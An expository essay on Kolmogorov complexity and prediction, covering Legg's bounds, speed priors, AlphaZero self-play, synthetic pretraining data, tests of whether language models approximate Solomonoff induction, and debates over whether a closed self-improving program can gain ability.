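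The result assumes averaging over all settings of the weights, while actual training adjusts a single setting step by step, so it isn't clear how closely the result describes training. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C in practice. He also doubts that every type of network favors short programs the way Solomonoff's method does, since some types, such as polynomials, can't imitate a general computer. The limit does show that the trade between stored information and early errors also occurs outside Solomonoff's method, which nobody can run.

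### Weights that save computation

A predictor can contain an exact program for a source and still not have time to run it. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that changes in steps. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. These three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a table with eight entries defines the rule.

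Suppose we want to know a cell's value ten steps from now. We can apply the eight-entry table across the row ten times, or we can look up the answer in a bigger table. The answer depends on 21 cells of the current row, so the bigger table needs 2^21 entries, or about two million. It always gives the same answer in one lookup instead of ten rounds, but takes up about 260,000 times as much space.

The big table still has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can fill it in by applying the small one. A network's weights may likewise hold much that a short program could recompute. That content would take up a lot of space but add little to K(M).

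Language models especially need such shortcuts. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, spend a limited amount of computation on each input. This prevents them from running many short algorithms that would generalize well. If a short program needs a thousand rounds of computation and the network can do only fifty, the network must get its answer some other way. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more rounds, but its context length still limits how many.

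Finzi and colleagues studied this tradeoff with a cellular automaton called rule 54. They trained some networks to predict a later row directly from the starting row, and others, which they call looped models, to work through the rows in between. For each amount of compute, they looked for the model with the lowest total of information in the model and remaining loss.

At low budgets, the direct models performed best, and the measured information in the best one, called its epiplexity, grew with the budget. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network can learn to recognize these patterns and predict from them without simulating every step, but there are many patterns and collisions to learn. Above a certain budget, a looped model suddenly became the best choice, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the looped model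 had probably learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly.

They also warn that such a case is uncommon. They expect more computation to reveal more structure, not less, when the data is natural and the computing budget is realistic. That seems right for language, since nobody knows of a short rule that would produce English text if run for long enough.

Other experiments show more directly that repeated computation can replace weights. *CHASE* (2026) tested networks on a synthetic task in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Networks did better when they passed the input through the same layers several times instead of once. Among three looped networks that did the same total computation, the one that used four layers six times did better than those that used six layers four times or twelve layers twice.

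Looping, or running a network's layers more than once, does not help it store facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared networks that used their layers once with networks of the same size that used them four times. Both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. A predictor cannot compute an arbitrary date of birth, so it must either store the date or receive it as input. It is unknown what share of a large language model's weights stores facts like this and what share saves computation.

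### Counting time as part of complexity

Legg's short predictor looks simple only because K ignores running time. Suppose we add one bit to a predictor's complexity each time the number of steps per guess doubles. The short predictor's running time would then add about 202 bits to its program length after 100 symbols, and about 2,002 bits after 1,000.

Legg remarks that his lower bound also holds under any complexity measure that counts running time. A predictor always fails on the sequence made by reversing each of its guesses. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so this sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore have about that complexity too. The same argument works if the measure counts memory.

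*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves a precise result of this type. It studies versions of Solomonoff's method that give less weight to slow programs, following a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. One version takes the usual weight of a program of length ℓ, which is 2^−ℓ, and divides it by the program's running time. A computer can approximate these versions as closely as we like, which is not possible for Solomonoff's method.

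These methods make few errors on any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the time to write the first n symbols grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The number of errors in those n symbols grows only like log n. But none of these methods can run in polynomial time on every input. If one did, its diagonal sequence, on which it is always wrong, would also take only polynomial time to compute. The method would then have to make few errors on that sequence, which is a contradiction.

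On a sequence that a program computes in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's original version makes each prediction in time polynomial in the sequence's length. But the method has to find one program among all those of similar length, so the number of steps in the calculation by Filan and colleagues includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program behind the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program this factor is 2^2,000, which makes the method infeasible even for short sequences.

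Legg considered limiting only the source's time or memory, but then his short predictor learns every sequence the source can produce, and the problem becomes trivial. He suggested that the only reasonable approach might be to restrict both the source and the predictor and ask how quickly the predictor learns. He expected this to be much harder to analyze.

Filan and colleagues describe an earlier result by Vladimir Vovk, who fixed a polynomial time limit in advance and let the source's program grow only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. A single polynomial-time predictor can then handle all such sources. But the length limit is severe, because a program allowed log₂ n bits can have only about 20 after a million symbols. Training a network can find far longer programs because it doesn't search through all of them, but for the same reason it isn't guaranteed to find the right one.

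### Simple structure in real data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that learning works in practice because real data are simple and different kinds of data share much of their structure. They start from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally badly on average across all possible ways of labeling the data. Almost all of those labelings are as random as coin tosses, and a classifier can't compress random labels by much more than its own complexity. For example, a 1,000-bit classifier can shorten a million random yes-or-no labels by only a little over 1,000 bits.

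Real labels, however, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from many fields. For most of the tables, the network and the compressed labels together took far fewer bits than the raw labels. They also converted the tables, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel per column. Networks designed for photographs still learned to classify these images well, even though neighboring pixels were unrelated.

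They found a preference for simplicity in language models too. They listed number sequences that short arithmetic formulas generate, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formula got longer, roughly as in Solomonoff's method. Untrained networks with random weights also produced repetitive sequences more often than expected by chance.

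A large trained model is useful because new sources often share structure with its training data. If a new source resembles those in the corpus, K(source|data) is much smaller than K(source), and the model makes few errors before it adapts. Without shared structure, the information stored in the model would not help it predict the new source.

But simplicity alone doesn't get around Legg's theorem, which shows that some simple sequences are still too hard for a simple predictor. The no-free-lunch theorems concern mostly random data, whereas Legg's theorem concerns C_n, where every sequence is simple when n is small. Prediction is feasible because real sources also seem to be quick to compute, and because a learner can find useful regularities in them without trying every program. The compression results are evidence for the second reason, at least for the kinds of data that people have collected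 and tried to predict.

### Sources that are quick to run but hard to predict

A source can be quick to run but infeasible to learn. For example, Legg's short predictor would eventually learn the output of a cryptographic random number generator, but only through a search that nobody could carry out without the secret key.

A larger predictor would not help either. The standard definition that Finzi and colleagues use allows an attacker a long table of advice, prepared in advance with unlimited computation, as long as the table's size is polynomial in the key's length. A network's weights could be such a table. If the generator meets the definition, even the best possible weights of that size give almost no advantage on a key chosen at random afterwards. A predictor that already stored the key would succeed at once, and might need only 256 extra bits, but a predictor without the key can't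 feasibly work it out from the output.

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of another cellular automaton, rule 30, while hiding up to five cells of the starting row. The networks eventually reached the best possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as we would expect if a network had to try every combination of the missing values.

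Weaker generators are learnable. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) studied generators that multiply the previous number by a constant, add another constant, and keep the remainder after dividing by a number m. Transformers learned to predict such sequences for m up to 2^32, including sequences with constants absent from the training data, partly by learning to factorize m. They learned how the whole family works during training, so for a new sequence they only had to infer its constants and starting point.

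Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, then studied generators that also scramble each number before releasing it. With up to 50 million weights and 5 billion training tokens, transformers learned to predict these generators for m up to 2^22, even when only one bit was released at a time. This goes beyond published classical attacks. The number of outputs a model needed to predict the next one grew with the square root of m. If this trend continued to m = 2^128, a model would need roughly 2^64 outputs, or 2 × 10^19.

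A language model's diagonal sequence is designed to make the model's predictions fail. It is also quick to generate, because each symbol takes about as long as one prediction.

Cryptographic and adversarial sources therefore show that some data is quick to generate but infeasible to predict. They are much weaker evidence against the explanation of why language models work, because little of what people write is meant to be unpredictable. Nobody expects a language model to predict the exceptions, such as passwords, keys and encrypted files.

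## Models trained on data they generate themselves

A language model gets nearly all of its information from text that people wrote. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without human examples. It started with the rules of a game and a network with random weights, and became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero uses these to search through possible continuations, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results, which are determined by the rules of the game. The next games use this slightly stronger network, which makes the search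 stronger too.

### Large weights with a short description

A short program produces AlphaZero's weights without outside data, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low however large the weight file is. In the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, let f be the training code and x the rules of the game plus a random seed. Suppose f takes 10^5 bits, x takes 10^4 bits and the weights fill a file of 10^9 bits. The complexity of the weights is then at most about 1.1 × 10^5 bits, roughly 1/9,000 of the file's size.

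Legg's theorem therefore constrains a predictor trained this way more tightly than one trained on text. The self-trained predictor's diagonal sequence is about as simple as its training code and rules. In this example, the predictor cannot belong to P_n for any n above about 110,000, and a larger network or a longer training run would hardly change that limit.

A copy of AlphaZero that has played one game against itself has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity as a copy that has played 10^20 games, because the two programs differ only in the number of games, which takes at most 67 bits to write. But the first copy plays Go almost at random, while the second should play extremely well. At a million games per second, training the second copy would take about three million years, which matters a great deal in practice but does not affect its Kolmogorov complexity.

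With unlimited time, a short program could play Go perfectly without weights by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. The weights store results of past computation so that the program doesn't have to repeat it before every move.

### What computation adds for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues treat AlphaZero as an apparent paradox. In Shannon's information theory, a deterministic computation cannot increase the entropy of its input, which is similar to the rule for K. By either measure, AlphaZero has learned almost nothing beyond the rules of the game. Finzi and colleagues respond that both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing time. An observer with limited computing time can read the training code but can't work out what thousands of hours of training would produce, so the finished weights give that observer new information.

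Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are both measured under a limit on computing time, and computation can increase both. When a cryptographic generator stretches a 256-bit key into a million bits, Shannon entropy stays at 256 bits. Time-bounded entropy rises by almost a million bits for an observer without the key, while epiplexity hardly rises.

A computation adds little if a short, fast program can undo it, because the observer can run that program and predict the original data instead. Finzi and colleagues conclude that synthetic training data should come from computations that are hard to undo. This isn't enough, since the cryptographic generator is hard to undo but its output is useless for learning.

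Experiments tested this with three cellular automata, called rules 15, 30 and 54. Each experiment started with random rows of 64 cells and applied one rule 48 times. Networks of the kind used for language then learned to predict the final row from the starting row, using 100 million tokens of data. The three programs that generated the data used the same amount of computation and differed only in the eight-bit table that defines the rule.

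Rule 15 produces periodic patterns and is easy to undo. The networks quickly learned to predict its output perfectly, so the data had little entropy or epiplexity. With rule 30, the loss did not fall, and the output had the highest possible time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the data had moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

The final row has almost no Kolmogorov complexity given the starting row under any of the rules, because a tiny program can apply the table 48 times. The differences between the rules appear only when computing time is limited. The experiment also shows that computation alone doesn't guarantee useful training data, since the networks had very little to learn from two of the three rules.

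### Learning more than the generating program contains

A model may need abilities that the program behind its data lacks. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model reads a murder mystery up to the point where the detective names the killer. To predict the name, the model must work it out from the clues. The mystery's author may have chosen the killer before inventing the clues, without having to solve the case.

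The experiment that hid cells of rule 30's starting row has the same structure. The generating program only applies the rule and deletes the cells, while the network has to infer them from the part of the final row it has already seen. With five hidden cells there are 32 possible starting rows, so identifying the correct one takes five bits of information, and the total loss settles at about that value. Measured epiplexity was higher when cells were hidden than when the whole starting row was visible.

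Another experiment used sequences made from eight different symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The generating program draws a random table of the probabilities of what follows each symbol, uses it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols, and then erases the table's entries for some of the eight. The network receives the incomplete table and the sequence. It can look up the probabilities for symbols whose entries remain, but it has to estimate the missing ones by keeping track of what has followed those symbols so far.

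The final losses matched the lowest a predictor could achieve by combining lookup and estimation. Epiplexity was higher when the program had erased the entries for one to seven symbols than when it had erased none or all eight, because only those cases require both methods. The network learned to estimate probabilities from a sequence, although the generating program contains no procedure for doing so.

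A program with unlimited time would not need such methods, because it could run the generator on every possible set of hidden values and keep those that fit. This takes only a few more instructions than the generator. A model with limited time needs cleverer methods, which take more bits. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much larger the best time-limited model can be than the program that generated its data, but they have not proved this.

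Another experiment used the same chess games in two formats to test whether the extra structure helps with new tasks. One format gave the moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. A short program can convert one format into the other. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but inferring the moves from the position is hard, and the position-first format had higher entropy and higher epiplexity at large enough computing budgets. After further training on two new tasks, models that had learned from the position-first format did about as well on chess puzzles as models that had learned from the other format, and were much better at judging which side was ahead.

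### Training on random programs

A network trained on a game learns about one narrow domain, but random programs could in principle generate data with every computable pattern. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used such programs to train networks to predict as Solomonoff's method does.

If we choose programs by tossing coins, the probability of choosing each program is exactly its weight in Solomonoff's method. Suppose we generate many programs this way, run each for a limited number of steps and train a network on the outputs. A network that learned to predict these outputs perfectly would make Solomonoff's predictions, restricted to programs that finish within the limit. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that training on this data produces such a network under assumptions they call unrealistic, including that the network can represent these predictions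 and that training finds them.

In the main experiment, each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and wrote at most 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained on this data were also slightly more accurate than guessing on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

Random programs rarely produce anything resembling what people want to predict. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of drawing one that does is tiny. The researchers suggest drawing more relevant programs more often, and they prove that a computable change to the sampling probabilities keeps the method universal as long as every program can still be drawn.

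### Abstract data before text

Several later projects use generated data to prepare a model for text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on moving patterns in a 12-by-12 grid whose cells each have one of ten states. A small network with random weights sets the rule for each pattern, so the model has to work out a new rule every time. They discarded patterns that gzip could compress to half their size or less.

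The models trained first on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, trained on 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times the amount of pattern data. Its final perplexity was about 6% lower than a model trained on text alone achieved. Perplexity measures how many equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among, and a 6% reduction saves about 0.09 bits per token. The model also reached the other model's final performance with only about 63% as many tokens.

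Preparing models with cellular automaton patterns even worked better than preparing them with 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. This early text probably added few new facts, because every model later trained on billions of tokens of text. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit of the patterns came through the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another, which suggests that the models had learned general ways of finding patterns in a sequence.

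The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. With 32 attempts per problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Code benefited most from simpler patterns, while web text and mathematics benefited most from more complex ones. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also combines data from simple algorithms with standard training data, and reports that this can give models abilities in language, code and informal mathematics that they don't learn from the standard data.

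### Training with no natural data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained networks entirely on data from programs. Like AlphaZero, their system starts with random weights. One network, the generator, writes short programs, and another, the learner, learns to predict their outputs.

To encourage the generator to write useful programs, the researchers reward it when training on a program's output would move the learner's weights along the same line as their recent progress. A sequence that the learner has mastered barely moves the weights, and random bytes move them in unrelated directions, so neither gets much reward. Rewarding outputs for being hard to predict would fail, because a program can make its output hard to predict by inserting random bytes.

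They trained networks of up to about 25 million weights on up to 34 billion tokens of program output, then measured how well the learners predicted natural data. They had used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but no network trained on natural data. Loss nevertheless fell steadily on text, images, speech, music and DNA as the researchers used more computation, C, following the formula

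L(C) = E + A · C^(−b).

For web text b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the loss above the floor E. Published values of b for training directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to reductions of about 10% to 20%. But b measures only how fast the loss approaches its floor, and the floor is higher for a model trained without natural data. Such a model can therefore approach its floor faster and still predict text much worse than a model trained directly on text.

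Performance improved far more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from a fixed distribution instead of using the trained generator. Among 164 million random programs, they found some that wrote arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that wrote Fibonacci numbers or powers. The trained generator produced programs for both within its first 512 rounds.

The learners also provided a better starting point for training on natural data. A network of 24 million weights finished training on sound recordings after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million when it started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training. These token counts also exclude the computation used for the earlier self-play.

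Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, which depends on how a particular world happens to be. Self-play can teach a network to notice that a word keeps recurring, but the researchers accept that contingent facts, such as the French word for "dog", must come from contact with the world. They regard their method as an addition to natural data. It is not known whether the results hold for models thousands of times larger.

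### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Training on random programs is meant to approximate Solomonoff's method directly. Some researchers argue that ordinary language models already approximate it. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that one could see a model's ability to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt as a sign of a rough approximation. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* makes the stronger claim that training approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs and that predicting the next token approximates his predictions.

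The argument uses a trained model to construct a family of programs. Each program contains a compressed copy of a text x, which the model can decode, and a random seed for generating a continuation. Adding up 2^−ℓ over these programs, where ℓ is a program's length, gives a quantity M̄(x). This cannot exceed Solomonoff's M(x), because M(x) includes every program whose output begins with x. Better training shortens the compressed copy of x, which raises M̄(x) closer to M(x).

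But the construction builds the model's weights into the universal machine, so they don't count toward the length of any program. On an ordinary machine, each program in the family would have to contain the weights. If the weights took 10^11 bits, the family's contribution to M(x) would shrink by a factor of 2^(10^11), and shorter programs could easily outweigh it. Sterkenburg warned about this freedom in choosing the machine.

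In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) object that raising a lower bound does not show that the bound approaches M(x). They also point out that the training loss rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training data and has no term that favors short programs. A network trained on outputs of random programs should move toward Solomonoff's predictions because its data already have his weighting toward short programs. Web text is not constructed to have that weighting. A language model trained on it might still learn to favor short programs, but the loss function alone doesn't show that it will.

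They therefore tested 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights. The models had to predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For comparison, they defined a set of 177,591 simple programs, such as ones that repeat a block or compute each digit from the previous two. The set is small enough that they could calculate the exact predictions of a mixture of its programs that favors shorter ones.

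The main test compares the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often that digit has appeared so far. A mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 0.10 assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the KT code's probability. Its total loss can therefore exceed the KT code's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, however long the sequence is. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the loss exceeded the KT code's by 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 bits for the median model and 128 bits for the worst.

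These numbers don't rule out an approximation to Solomonoff's method, because the researchers chose the weight of 0.10, whereas Solomonoff's method weights the KT code according to the length of the programs that compute it. If the shortest program were 150 bits long and the others added little weight, the method itself could fall about 150 bits behind the KT code, more than any of the tested models did. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a similar guarantee with a larger constant.

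A better test is whether the gap stops growing. Over 256 digits, it settled at between 7 and 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit, as it would for a mixture that gave the KT code a smaller weight. It kept growing for three others, which is evidence against such a guarantee for those models, although their gaps might still level off after more digits.

The setup also affected the results. The researchers considered only the probabilities each model gave to the three digits and rescaled them to add up to 1, which in one case discarded up to 83% of the model's probability. Larger models seemed to favor short programs more in one family and less in another, and putting spaces between the digits changed both patterns. The models had to predict each digit without first writing out any reasoning.

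The tests give good reason to doubt that ordinary training automatically produces Solomonoff's weighting. They don't rule out that larger models, or models that can write and run programs, could approximate his predictions on some tasks.

### Where computation can replace a corpus

The rules of chess determine which side, if either, can force a win from any position, even though nobody can calculate the answer for most positions. A program that contains the rules therefore has all the information it needs to play well and lacks only the time to work out how. It can also determine exactly who won each finished game with almost no computation. This is why short code can become a very strong player without outside data if it can use enough computation.

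Zenil and colleagues note that proving theorems and speeding up software have the same advantage. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, and a computer can measure whether a rewritten program runs faster and passes its tests. The model may generate all the examples, but a separate check determines which are correct. Such feedback is much harder to get for questions about history or medicine, where a program may generate a plausible answer but have no way to check it without evidence from the outside world.

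Success in domains like Go is compatible with Legg's theorem. A short program can play Go perfectly, so the theorem doesn't require a strong Go player to be complex. That program would be impossibly slow, but self-play turns it into a large, fast network that plays very well.

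## The claim that a self-improving program gains little without outside information

A program that rewrites itself without outside information provably gains almost no Kolmogorov complexity. Several writers have concluded that it can therefore gain almost no ability, but this does not follow. AlphaZero became far stronger at Go while the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights barely changed.

### How slowly a closed program's complexity can grow

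Suppose a program P₁ writes a program P₂ that is meant to be better, P₂ writes P₃, and so on. Suppose also that the system is closed and deterministic, so it receives no input and tosses no coins. P₁ and the number n then determine the nth version completely. A short wrapper can run P₁, run the program that P₁ writes, and continue until it reaches P_n. Therefore

K(P_n) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + O(1).

Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits. Legg uses a code that also marks where the number ends and takes at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. For the millionth version, the number takes about 20 bits and the full code about 30. If P₁ has a complexity of 10^5 bits, reaching the millionth version can add only 0.03% to that, plus the fixed length of the wrapper. Reaching the quintillionth version (n = 10^18) could add only about 73 bits, plus the wrapper.

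This is a much tighter limit than the general rule that a program's output is at most a constant more complex than the program. If the constant were 500 bits, applying the general rule once per generation would allow 500 million bits of growth over a million generations. The growth cannot add up like this because the same wrapper works for every generation and only the count changes.

Producing many candidates and keeping the best doesn't help either. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner of their competition. The winner is no more complex than the code that sets up the competition, however intricate it looks. A few million random changes from outside the program would quickly raise the complexity, but there is no reason to expect them to improve anything.

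Legg's bound shows that a predictor in P_n has a complexity of about n or more, so a closed program that starts at 10^5 bits cannot write a predictor in P_n for n equal to a million within any feasible number of rewrites. This result seems to complete the pessimistic argument. If every gain in ability required a comparable gain in complexity, a closed program would have to stop improving almost at once.

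### Mahoney's model of self-improvement

In June 2008, the programmer Matt Mahoney posted *Is there a model for RSI?* to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone could simulate recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which agents make themselves more intelligent, without outside advice or an external test to choose the winners. One argument he listed against RSI was the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine more complex than itself. One argument he listed in favor was that about 10^7 bits of genetic information had produced brains able to learn 10^9 bits.

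Peter de Blanc replied that the claim about Turing machines is false. In his example, which McCabe (2008) quotes, a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its infinitely many descendants are all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. Some machine in the series must therefore produce a copy more complex than itself.

The example refutes the claim that complexity can never increase but is consistent with the log n limit. Machine number one million differs from the first machine only in its model number, which takes about 20 bits to write. Complexity can also fall from one generation to the next, because a round number such as 2^20 has a shorter description than most of its neighbors.

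Mahoney later defined recursive self-improvement formally in a paper that Yampolskiy (2015) summarizes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. A goal is a function that scores each output, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising with more running time. Roughly, one program improves on another if at some point it scores higher and the other never overtakes it again. A program is recursively self-improving if it writes a successor that improves on it, the successor does the same, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth version is at most O(log n). This bound treats the complexity of the first version as a constant and omits it, although in practice it may be nearly all of the total.

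Yampolskiy takes the proof to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice without outside information. But the definition allows trivial improvements. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and the nth program prints n + t when it has t steps to run. Each program eventually stays ahead of the one before, but only a counter changes, as in de Blanc's example.

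Mahoney saw this difficulty while he was drafting the paper. Denis (2008), another member of the list, had objected that self-rewriting is an illusion because there is no real difference between a program and the data it changes. Mahoney agreed and conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from any simple program whose output would improve with more time.

He suggested that true self-improvement should use only information that was available at the start. Under this rule, he might count computer-aided design of faster computers as self-improvement, but not machine learning, human education or evolution. Training a language model on a corpus would not count, and the log n limit would not apply to it.

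Mahoney also thought Legg had proved that an agent cannot predict a system more complex than itself. He inferred that self-improvement must work by trial and error, since an agent could not predict a more complex successor's behavior. Legg's Lemma 3.2 contradicts this reading, since even a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn sequences far more complex than itself.

A program may still be unable to predict a particular successor, because the successor could contain a copy of the program and do the opposite of whatever the copy predicts. This would take only a few extra instructions. But the program may be able to prove that a successor is better without predicting everything the successor will do. If it can prove that a new sorting routine always returns the correct order in fewer steps than its current one, it can adopt the routine without predicting how the routine will sort any particular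 list.

### Why a better program need not be more complex

Random bits add complexity without adding ability, and Yudkowsky argues that a very simple program can also be extremely capable. Suppose a 400-bit program simulates a universe in which life evolves, spreads across galaxies and spends trillions of years on science. The civilization then has a complexity of at most about 400 bits, far less than a human programmer's. Yudkowsky thinks we would still have good reason to call the civilization powerful.

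McCabe makes a similar point with ordinary hardware. A billion personal computers are probably not vastly more complex than one, since a short instruction can specify a billion copies, but they can do far more work.

In 2023, a Twitter user called atroyn revived the argument, presenting it as a proof that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the proof and replies to it. Atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and argues that a more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity and so must be more complex itself. Self-improvement would then require a program to write something more complex than itself, which atroyn considers impossible.

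The reply is that better predictors need not be more complex. Solomonoff's method has a short definition, while a bad predictor can be extremely complex if it makes a different arbitrary mistake in every situation. One commenter describes a program that stores a hundred measurements of a ball's path above the Moon and draws straight lines between them. A better program describes the path as a parabola, using the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. If each measurement takes 100 bits, the first program needs 10,000 bits of data, while the second might need only a few hundred. A program that could fit curves could turn the first into the second without new measurements.

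Atroyn's argument works better if we assume that the original program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Any program that predicts better must then be at least as complex, and any successor the original writes can be at most slightly more complex than the original. But there is no reason to expect a program written by people to be the shortest possible for its level of performance. Most programs are far from it, so they could become both simpler and better. Since nobody can compute K in general, it would also be hard to tell when a program had become the shortest possible.

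One commenter suggests that even the shortest program could do what we would call self-improvement before making each prediction. From the outside, this would look like one fixed program that takes a long time to answer. Kolmogorov complexity treats the whole process as a single program, so it doesn't measure any improvement within it.

Yampolskiy gives another impossibility argument that has the same weakness. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting could count as part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it, which is a contradiction. Informally, the argument is that a program that can produce a more intelligent program must already be that intelligent.

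This is a contradiction only if being able to solve a problem means solving it eventually, with no time limit. Suppose a program needs a month to rewrite itself and can then solve the problem in a minute. Before the rewrite, it could not solve it within an hour, and afterwards it can. Yudkowsky compares the claim that a builder must be as smart as what it builds to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

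A program can become faster without any change in its complexity. Yampolskiy describes an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, working on its own source code. It might speed itself up by 20% the first time and 3% the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. If it still produces the same translations, its complexity as a function has not changed. The compiler stops improving because it runs out of changes it can make, not because of the log n limit.

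### Training a model on its own outputs

Zenil and colleagues make a narrower argument about language models that learn from their own text. They accept that computation can reveal consequences of existing information, but they object that training a model to reproduce its own outputs gives it no direction in which to improve.

Let Q be the probabilities that the current model assigns to possible outputs, and let R be those of its successor. If the successor trains on outputs drawn from Q, its average loss is

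H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q), the entropy of the current model's outputs, does not depend on the successor R. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor by this measure is an exact copy of the current model.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the current model gives heads a probability of 70%. On data generated by the model, a successor that copies the 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits per toss, while one that gives the correct 90% has an average loss of 1.10 bits. Training on these data would move even a correct successor back toward 70%.

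In practice each generation learns from a limited sample, so the copies are not exact. Suppose each generation draws 1,000 outputs from the previous one and uses their frequencies as its probabilities. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, and calculate that it falls by an average of 0.1% per generation. After 1,000 generations, about 63% of the original diversity is gone. If the sampling is truly random, the log n limit no longer applies, but the new bits are noise. The diversity calculation describes simple resampling, and real training may behave differently.

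Outside data can correct the errors even when its share of the training data keeps shrinking. In a simple model, the share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. After 999 rounds, only a thousandth of the original error remains. If the shares instead fall as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the total amount of correction, and that a small share of real data is not necessarily a problem.

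They also tested closed and open loops on 48 binary sequences generated by simple rules. In each loop, the program started with eight observed bits and had 14 rounds to identify the rule. In the closed loop, it chose a rule that fit the bits so far, used that rule to generate another bit, and added the bit to its evidence. In the open loops, it received the true value of one unknown bit per round.

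The closed loop predicted 53.8% of the bits in the continuation correctly, barely better than chance, and found the correct rule for one of the 48 sequences. When the program was given true bits from random positions, accuracy rose to 99.0% and it found the correct rule for 42 sequences. In all the loops, the chosen rules fit the accumulated evidence perfectly, so that fit did not show that the closed loop was making no progress.

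This result is close to inevitable. The 48 rules came from a set of 11,250, and it takes between 13 and 14 bits to single out one rule from a set that size. Eight observed bits are not enough to identify most rules, and the closed loop never received more. The experiment clearly illustrates the effect of missing information, but it doesn't test whether a closed system can get better at tasks for which it already has all the information.

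In a second experiment, which is more relevant to that question, the researchers fixed the evidence at 16 bits and searched through longer and longer programs for ones that fit. Predictions improved as the search grew, even without new data. At the largest search limit, an average over all the fitting programs predicted 74.8% of the next 64 bits, compared with 54.4% for a small transformer trained on the same 16 bits. However, the researchers had helped the search considerably by making sure the correct rules were among the candidates.

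Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement needs a criterion that does not merely reflect the model's existing predictions. They accept that game rules or a proof checker can provide one, but such a criterion doesn't have to come from outside the system. A proof checker is a short program, so P₁ could contain one from the beginning. A closed program could then keep finding new proofs, and the log n limit would still hold.

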